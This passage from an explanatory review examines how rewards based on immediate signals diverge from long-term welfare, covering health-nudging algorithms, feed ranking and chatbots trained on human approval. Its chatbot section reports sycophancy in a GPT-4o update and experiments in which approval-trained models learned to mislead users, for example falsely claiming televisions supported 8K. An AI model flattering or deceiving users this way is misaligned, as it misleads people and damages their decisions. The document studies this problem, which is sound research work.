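The algorithm estimates how a higher dosage affects later step counts and compares this with the immediate benefit. Suppose a message would add 60 steps now but reduce the effect of later messages by 80 steps in total. The algorithm would send this message under the original reward but not under the corrected rule.

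The designers kept the half-hour step count as the basic reward because the algorithm could learn from it several times a day. One person produces only a few hundred of these counts in three months, and daily life makes them very noisy. Learning every long-term effect from so little data would have been slow and unstable, so the designers corrected only for the delayed harm they most expected.

Everyone in the 90-day trial that followed used the learning algorithm, so the trial could show how the algorithm behaved, but not whether the dosage term made people more active than they would have been without it. The algorithm also makes some of its choices at random, so a pattern that looks like learning about a particular person may have arisen by chance. Ghosh and colleagues later developed a method to check for this by rerunning the algorithm on simulated data.

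Oralytics applies a similar idea to brushing teeth. An electronic toothbrush records each session, and an algorithm decides twice a day whether to send an encouraging message. Trella and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, measure quality as the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The reward is:

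reward = brushing quality − cost of sending a message

There is no penalty when the app doesn't send a message. Sending one adds a penalty if the person has been brushing well lately and has received messages at more than half of recent opportunities. It adds another if the person has received messages at more than 80% of recent opportunities, however well they have been brushing.

A user who has brushed well recently and received messages at 60% of opportunities would therefore trigger the first penalty. A user who has brushed badly and received messages at the same rate would not, because they may still need the reminders. At 85%, a message to either user would trigger a penalty.

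This penalty is the designers' estimate of future annoyance, expressed in seconds of brushing. Nobody observes it directly, and the designers chose its size by testing different values in simulations. The reward is therefore still a heuristic, but it includes a delayed harm. If the penalties are too large, the app will not send a message when one would have helped. That error would come from wrong weights rather than a short time window.

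The first Oralytics trial ran from 2023 to 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. As in HeartSteps, the algorithm chose messages for everyone. Trella and colleagues used the results to assess how the algorithm had learned, and planned a second phase with a randomized control group. Neither programme has shown that its correction prevents illness, such as heart disease or tooth decay, but their designers measured the problem before trying to fix it. The learned policy in the much larger Fitbit trial described earlier had no term for this delayed negative effect.

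### Newer tools with published targets

In January 2026, Medicare began testing a programme called WISeR, which makes an insurer's incentive unusually easy to see. The test covers six states and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for worn knees. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for measures of quality.

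Averted spending is a reasonable target when a treatment does not work, and Medicare chose services with a record of waste or fraud. But refusing an operation saves the same amount whether or not the patient would have benefited. The saving also appears immediately, while continued pain or the expense of a later, larger operation may not be counted. The quality adjustment has to make up for both problems, so its weight matters as much as the software's accuracy. Better predictions would not fix a flaw in the contract's incentives.

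In the same month, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew common prescriptions for chronic conditions under a state pilot. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company reported that in earlier tests on 500 urgent-care cases, the system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. Agreement with doctors is a useful safety check, but it doesn't measure whether patients do better, and urgent-care cases differ from renewals of long-term drugs.

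The state's measures for the pilot include prompt refills, whether patients keep taking their medicine, safety, and satisfaction. Prompt refills matter for someone who might otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets. But a patient whose muscle pain comes from one of their drugs may do better to stop taking it, which would count as a failure in a tally of completed refills. This is a possible weakness in the measure, and no one has reported such a harm from the pilot.

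Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses have had public targets for longer. The Omnipod 5, for example, changes the flow of insulin every five minutes to bring glucose toward a target that users can set with their doctors, from roughly 6 to 8 millimoles per litre. Someone who lives alone and fears low glucose during the night can choose a higher target. The pump still acts on glucose alone, but the user has some say in how to weigh the immediate danger of low glucose against the risk that higher glucose will cause complications years later.

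## Social media feeds and other engagement-driven services

A social media service infers what users want from their engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Few users adjust how it picks their posts, whereas someone with an insulin pump can choose its target. The service gets a score from engagement within seconds, but a user's regret may come the next morning and usually goes unrecorded.

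### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter's users (the service is now called X) write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review. A typical service narrows them down in steps:

1. It removes illegal material.
2. It selects a set of candidate posts for the user.
3. For each candidate, it predicts how likely the user is to click, reply or take other actions, and how long they will watch.
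4. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It shows the posts with the highest totals first, with advertisements in between.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted "favourite" (a like).

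Suppose a woman uses a feed mainly to keep up with friends, and the feed has two posts it could show her. In this invented example, a favourite has a weight of 1, a reply 27, and each second of viewing 0.01.

| Post | Chance of favourite | Chance of reply | Expected viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photos of her first half-marathon | 30% | 1% | 15 seconds | 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.72 |
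| A stranger's insult about people who vote as she does | 3% | 5% | 30 seconds | 0.03 + 1.35 + 0.30 = 1.68 |

The insult goes to the top of the feed. If she replies, she may spend 20 minutes arguing and wish the next day that she had not. Every prediction in the table could be accurate, so a better prediction model would not help her. The ranking depends on the weights, and the insult comes first whenever a reply has a weight above 3.

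Companies look further ahead than a single click. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with experts from industry and universities for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They report that teams usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and may then spend 6 to 12 months comparing its users with a group that never received it. Companies also set goals for retention, or how many people keep coming back. But working out which ranking weights would retain the most users takes many large, long experiments, and the experts had not agreed on a method.

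### When longer use means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user whose impulses conflict with their considered choices. After each item, the user continues to the next one on impulse with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the user decides deliberately whether to stay.

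After each item there is also a probability q that the user would still benefit from more. While that lasts, an item is worth v on average and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. This first part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user has then had enough, but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. The averages for a whole session are:

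items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative net value does not open the service. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises when v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| about 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

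A company that made its content steadily more moreish (harder to stop consuming) would see sessions double in length while their value to the user fell to zero, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net value.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If better content raised q to 0.95 and p stayed at 0, the user would again view 20 items but would gain 20. The company would see the same session length in both cases. Some moreishness may be good for the user, because gripping content is often more enjoyable. If v increased with moreishness, so that it was 2 + 0.4p instead of 2, the user would do best at a p of 0.5, with a net value of 11. Sessions would be longest at a p of about 0.93, where the net value is again zero.

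The company in this model wants only to make its users better off, but it fails because it can't observe how much they benefit from what they do, only their behaviour. The model assumes that a person's considered judgement determines whether they are better off, though someone who enjoys an impulsive hour of videos might disagree.

### Do people use feeds more than they want to?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for this conflict in a randomized experiment. About 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, according to Brookings. In one part of the experiment, people given a temporary incentive to use social media less kept using it less after the incentive ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. In another part, people could limit their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. Their choice to set limits suggests that they sometimes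 used their phones more than they wanted to.

Allcott and colleagues used an economic model based on these results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For a person who spends two hours a day on it, that would be about 37 minutes. The estimate does not show how much of the problem comes from ranking, since a chronological feed could also become a habit.

To test Twitter's engagement-based ranking, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

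Users rated the engagement-based posts slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the engagement-based political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-based posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). The study covers one moment in each person's feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

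Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared these with the values the users said they held, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The values in posts from accounts people had chosen to follow had an average correlation of 0.30 with their own, but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. Replies may partly explain this mismatch.

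The posts people marked as favourites fitted their values (correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 and 0.06). People often reply to object, so a ranking that weights replies heavily may show them more posts they object to. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a repeat of the main study, the promoted values again conflicted with those of Democrats but very slightly matched those of Republicans.

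Companies have seen similar patterns. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, writing in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In the two-post example, the same change would cut the insult's score to 0.33 and put the half-marathon post first.

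### Early results that later reversed

A short test can mislead a company even if it cares only about its own business. Showing more advertisements on a search page may raise income at once, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them all. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this effect at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

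To isolate this learning, the researchers showed one group of users a changed set of advertisements for about three months while another group saw the usual set. They then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. They also tracked the learning as it happened by comparing the first group with users who saw the changed set for only a day.

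People's willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Google used this finding to build a measure that predicts long-term effects from early data, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers report that the reduction benefited both users and the business.

Cunningham and colleagues collected similar reversals from feeds:

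- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
- Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users did. After two years, they were less active.

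A test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse option in both cases. Here the company and the user share the same long-term interest, and a longer test helps them both.

A system that sends the notifications people are most likely to tap will often alert those who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that estimates how much difference each notification makes. This model sent far fewer notifications than one based on predicted taps, and engagement did not fall.

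### Recent tests of other rankings

The largest recent experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared feed rankings over six months. Its 9,386 American participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer and installed a browser extension that could change their feeds. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others received one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or one that added news from reliable sources.

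The table gives the average effects of the five alternatives together.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political sides | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day lower |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day lower |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day higher |
| Well-being | no detectable effect |

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the services. The results suggest that a company could rank posts differently without much drop in use, but not that doing so would improve users' lives. The extension did not work on phones, so people may have spent much of their time on the ordinary feeds.

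Small effects on well-being are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A simple experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An average can also hide larger effects on a few people. For example, diet videos may be harmless for most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

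Other researchers have included users' stated opinions in the ranking. In the two-post example, suppose the service predicts a 60% chance that the woman would say she wants more posts like her friend's about the half-marathon, and a 10% chance that she would say so about the insult. With a weight of 2 on this prediction, the friend's post scores 1.92 and the insult 1.88, so the friend's post ranks first.

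*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test of this approach on a short-video service. Using satisfaction questionnaires to help rank videos raised reported satisfaction, viewing time and likes. The paper interprets this as lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that. At YouTube, for example, the effect of demoting tabloid-style videos reversed sometime between the third week and the third month.

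*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that asks people to reflect on what they are watching and adjusts to their answers. Of the posts its users saw, 49% were the kind they had asked for, compared with 20% for people using the ordinary version. Its users also rated their time as better spent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The feed did not clearly reduce the kinds of post they wanted to avoid.

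### The case for engagement

Engagement still carries a lot of information about what people value. Someone who watches a cooking series to the end, saves the recipes and returns the next week probably found it worthwhile, and nobody would answer a survey about every post. Designers can also choose better kinds of engagement to measure. The experts at the workshop thought that actions which take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, predicted whether a user would stay better than quick actions did. When YouTube began to count viewing time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

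A chronological feed, the obvious alternative, also has problems. In 2020, some Facebook and Instagram users received roughly chronological feeds for three months. They spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, but the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This comparison makes ranking by engagement look somewhat better than it is, because the companies' normal rankings also penalize low-quality posts.

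People's stated preferences are not a perfect guide either. Answers change with the wording of the question, and a person may like a post without thinking it is good for the world. One company's model for predicting survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. The settings people choose are no more reliable, because they depend on the default. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure can be taken as the share of people who wanted the numbers hidden.

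People may also ask for things that are bad for public debate. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's feed by what that person said they wanted. The posts in the new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer of them came from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

Companies lose money when users leave. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix, which charges a subscription, ranks titles by signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they are proxies for long-term retention. A member who regretted the time they spent on the service would have good reason to cancel, so Netflix has an interest in keeping members satisfied.

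### Where retention and a user's aims part

Retention covers a longer period, but it can still fail to measure how much users benefit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user keeps coming back as long as the net value is above zero. A service that gives them 1 unit of value per session therefore retains them as well as one that gives them 10, and its sessions are almost twice as long. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to prefer the less valuable service.

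Habit widens the gap. In the model, users can foresee how long they will stay, and they avoid the service if it isn't worth using, but Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Some may therefore return to a service that leaves them worse off. Others may stay because their friends or customers are there. A long-term retention figure would count all of them as successes.

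A retention measure would also count some successes as failures. If a man deletes a video app because he wants to spend his evenings with his children, he has done what he wanted, but the company records a lost user. The company would have to ask users why they left to tell him apart from someone who found the videos dull.

### What courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the verdict, which came a day after one in New Mexico that campaigners also welcomed. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* gives the Los Angeles award as $6 million.

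In June, the judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict that held them liable for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Another trial of Meta began in August, and Hutchinson wrote that the damages could reach $1 trillion (*Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026).

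Critics dispute both the law and the science behind these cases. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230 by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. Section 230 is the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The article also argues that the verdicts rest on an idea, social media addiction, that experts reject. Allcott and colleagues' evidence of habit and weak self-control does not settle that dispute, because people can have both without a medical addiction.

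In the Los Angeles case, one jury heard evidence about one person and held two companies responsible for harm from the way they designed their services. The verdict does not show how often such harm occurs. A finding about addictive design also does not show that the ranking objective caused the harm, because the design includes other features, such as autoplay and notifications. A company could switch from ranking posts by predicted replies to ranking them by what users say they want, and leave those features in place. To measure the harm from ranking, researchers would have to change only the ranking weights and follow users long enough to see the effects on their lives.

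## Chatbots trained on immediate approval

Social media feeds learn mostly from what people do, while chatbots also learn from which replies people say they prefer. Stated preferences avoid some of the problems with clicks, since someone who spends 20 minutes arguing with a stranger under a post can still say the post was bad. But people usually give these judgements within seconds of reading a reply, before they have acted on it.

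### How approval becomes a reward

A company first trains a language model to predict text and imitate good answers. It then often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two replies to the same message, much as they compared clips of behaviour in the earlier example. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to score new replies, and the company trains the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

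Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training on immediate approval works well when people can judge success immediately, such as whether an explanation is clear or a program runs. Advice is harder to judge because the person has to guess what will happen if they follow it, and the reply itself can change that guess.

Suppose a customer wants a television only if it supports 8K resolution, and there is a 30% chance, based on the chatbot's information, that a particular television does. Buying a television with 8K is worth +1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

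| Reply | Customer's choice | Value the customer expects when rating | Average value in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 30% chance that it supports 8K" | buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "It supports 8K" | buys it | +1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

The false reply scores higher when ratings are given immediately, because they reflect the expected value. If customers rate the replies after delivery, the honest reply scores higher on average because the ratings reflect what they received. Adding more raters would not fix the immediate ratings, because all the raters would have the same false information.

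### The argument that alignment is "myopic"

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that this weakness is common to current methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They say these methods assume that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. Training a model on written principles instead of ratings helps only partly, because developers still mostly judge one reply at a time.

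They describe possible conflicts in four areas of life:

- **Thinking:** a chatbot saves effort now, but the user may lose skills they no longer practise.
- **Relationships:** it offers company and advice, but the user may become less tolerant of friction with other people.
- **Emotions:** it comforts the user, but they may come to depend on it.
- **Identity:** it gives the user a place to explore who they are, but they may trust their own judgement less.

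Denton and colleagues argue that training on short-term approval can make these harms worse, though they state that it is not the only driver. Their paper reviews other people's research, so its strength depends on whether training on approval changes how chatbots behave, whether that behaviour affects users, and whether the effect lasts.

### From approval to behaviour

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

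OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

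Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. The company still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The fault may therefore have been in how OpenAI weighted the reward signals, as well as in the short period the ratings cover.

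Several kinds of test failed to stop the release:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

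OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that isolated the timing of feedback. They trained small language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot could see every feature of every option, but the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. The customer made a choice and then picked the better of two conversations.

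When the simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, its satisfaction rose during training while the real value of its choices fell. In the shopping task, the average value ended below zero. One trained model said that two televisions supported 8K when neither did.

In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what happens after the choice, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The customer gives its judgement only after seeing the simulated outcome. The simulation can contain mistakes, but it does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by making false promises.

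The researchers then tested both kinds of shopping chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement, with 1 for the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
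|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that training on immediate approval can lead a model to mislead people, at least when it has information they cannot check. Williams and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that models trained on feedback from simulated users could learn to manipulate them.

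Both experiments used simulated people to train the models, and Liang's team chose a task with a clear right answer. It is much easier to simulate whether a television supports 8K than whether someone will be glad they left their job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### From flattery to users' judgement

Researchers studying the effects of flattery usually instruct a model to flatter instead of training it to. This shows how flattery affects people, whatever caused the model to flatter.

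In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is in chatbots. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

They then ran three experiments on conflicts between people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers on scales from 1 to 7.

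| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could create a loop in which people reward flattery and companies then train models to flatter more.

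These experiments strongly support an immediate effect on judgement, though the effect was smaller for real conflicts than imagined ones. They measured what people intended to do, but not whether they later apologised. In the imagined dilemmas, the comparison reply disagreed with the participant, so some of the difference may come from that criticism rather than from the flattery in the other reply.

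*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one of its studies, 1,099 people considered conflicts after a single conversation with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or find it harder to see that person's point of view, than those who used the neutral one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because a person can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more, but it suggests the harm to judgement has limits.

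In another of their studies, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and chose which to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favour responses that make users feel understood, even though users had not found the advice more useful.

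### From one conversation to lasting effects

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and others were not assigned one. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot became more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). However, they spent as much time with other people, and their mood was no different. Three of the study's four main outcomes showed no clear effect, including how well people felt understood by others and how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong. Satisfaction with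 social interactions was an exploratory measure, so the small difference between the groups needs confirmation.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a month of conversations with AI that seeks a relationship with its user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People felt better at first, but this benefit faded as they continued. They would still have rated the early conversations well, so immediate feedback would have overstated the benefit, although the study does not show lasting harm.

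Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first long experiments on chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

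People with the expressive voice used the chatbot most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. The version people used most did not have the worst results. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

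In the study, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, saw others less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall. Denton and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chatbots contribute to long-term withdrawal and loneliness, but it does not support so strong a conclusion.

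*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, has the same gap. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot used personal information or remembered earlier conversations. Repeated use contributed more than this personalisation to changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it.

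Few studies have checked what happens after people act on a chatbot's advice. In one by Luettgau and colleagues, described by Akbulut and colleagues, people reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Anderson and colleagues note that the participants' well-being did not improve as a result. How often people follow advice would therefore be a poor measure of its value.

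Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants and randomly assigned them to abstain for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The groups' emotional states did not differ clearly at any point.

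This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can cause social harm that continues after people stop. But only 442 people answered the final survey (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group), so differences in who replied could have affected the later result. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers.

The study is weak evidence that approval-based training caused the loneliness. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for practical tasks, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help when they didn't have it. An honest chatbot that answered every question well could replace those conversations just as easily. This fits the Google researchers' own caution that training is only one driver.

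The third link is therefore the weakest. Experiments have found some small effects over a few weeks, alongside many null results. No one has trained two chatbots that differ only in whether people rated them immediately or later, and then followed their users for months. Such an experiment would test all three links together.

### Evidence of benefit

A chatbot built for well-being can also help over several weeks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 US students an app called Flourish and put the others on a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks with users about their mood and suggests activities, many of them away from the phone, such as complimenting someone or taking a walk.

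After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness also fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging grew. Depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change. The researchers measured all this while students still had the app, so the benefits may not last after students stop using it.

Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Students on the waiting list received no alternative, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme or expecting it to help. The trial does show that using a chatbot for several weeks need not make people lonelier, but the researchers did not test whether Flourish does better than a general chatbot trained on ratings.

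Denton and colleagues also accept that chatbots can have lasting benefits. A person who practises a difficult conversation with a chatbot may be more confident having it in real life, and companion chatbots may reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have some friends. They also cite evidence that carefully designed AI support can help students develop over time. Responses that users immediately approve of can therefore also benefit them in the long term, and removing everything that users enjoy would be a mistake.

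### Proposals for a longer view

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies keep immediate preferences as the goal for tasks such as coding and summarising, but offer at least one optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. A user could choose whether the chatbot should carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them as a coach would. If the chatbot disagreed with the user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

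One example is a person who repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once. After weeks of such replies, the person may wish they had faced the situation sooner, but ratings of individual replies would not measure that regret.

They describe three ways to train for the longer result, in order of cost:

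1. Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its forecasts as earlier rewards.
3. Ask people about regret or progress days or weeks later, and compare whole conversations by those answers.

The first two give quick feedback but could repeat the problems of medical surrogates if the features or forecasts predict poorly. The third measures what people think later, but few may answer, and the chatbot's influence is hard to separate from everything else that happened.

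Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. They say their mode would be optional, in response to the view that ordinary preference training is the best default. They answer concerns about privacy and noisy data by saying that follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects. They address the risk of paternalism by letting users choose and reverse the mode, though they concede that labels and default settings can still steer people. They also reject the idea that a better interface would be enough, because a model trained for approval would still undermine it.

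In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred the flattering chatbot even after trying the alternatives. An optional, less flattering mode would respect that preference, but it might not reach the people whose judgement flattery affects most.

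## Rewards built to follow long-term outcomes and personal priorities

Anderson and colleagues propose giving chatbots early rewards based on forecasts of long-term outcomes. These rewards are only as good as the forecasts. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out when such forecasts are reliable. Their method combines several early measurements into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, using past data to set the weight of each measurement.

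### Forecasting a late outcome

The method uses two sets of data. An experiment shows how a treatment changes the early measurements, but ends too soon to show the late outcome. Older records of other people contain the early measurements and the late outcome, but not the treatment. In the simplest version, the forecast adds up one term for each early measurement:

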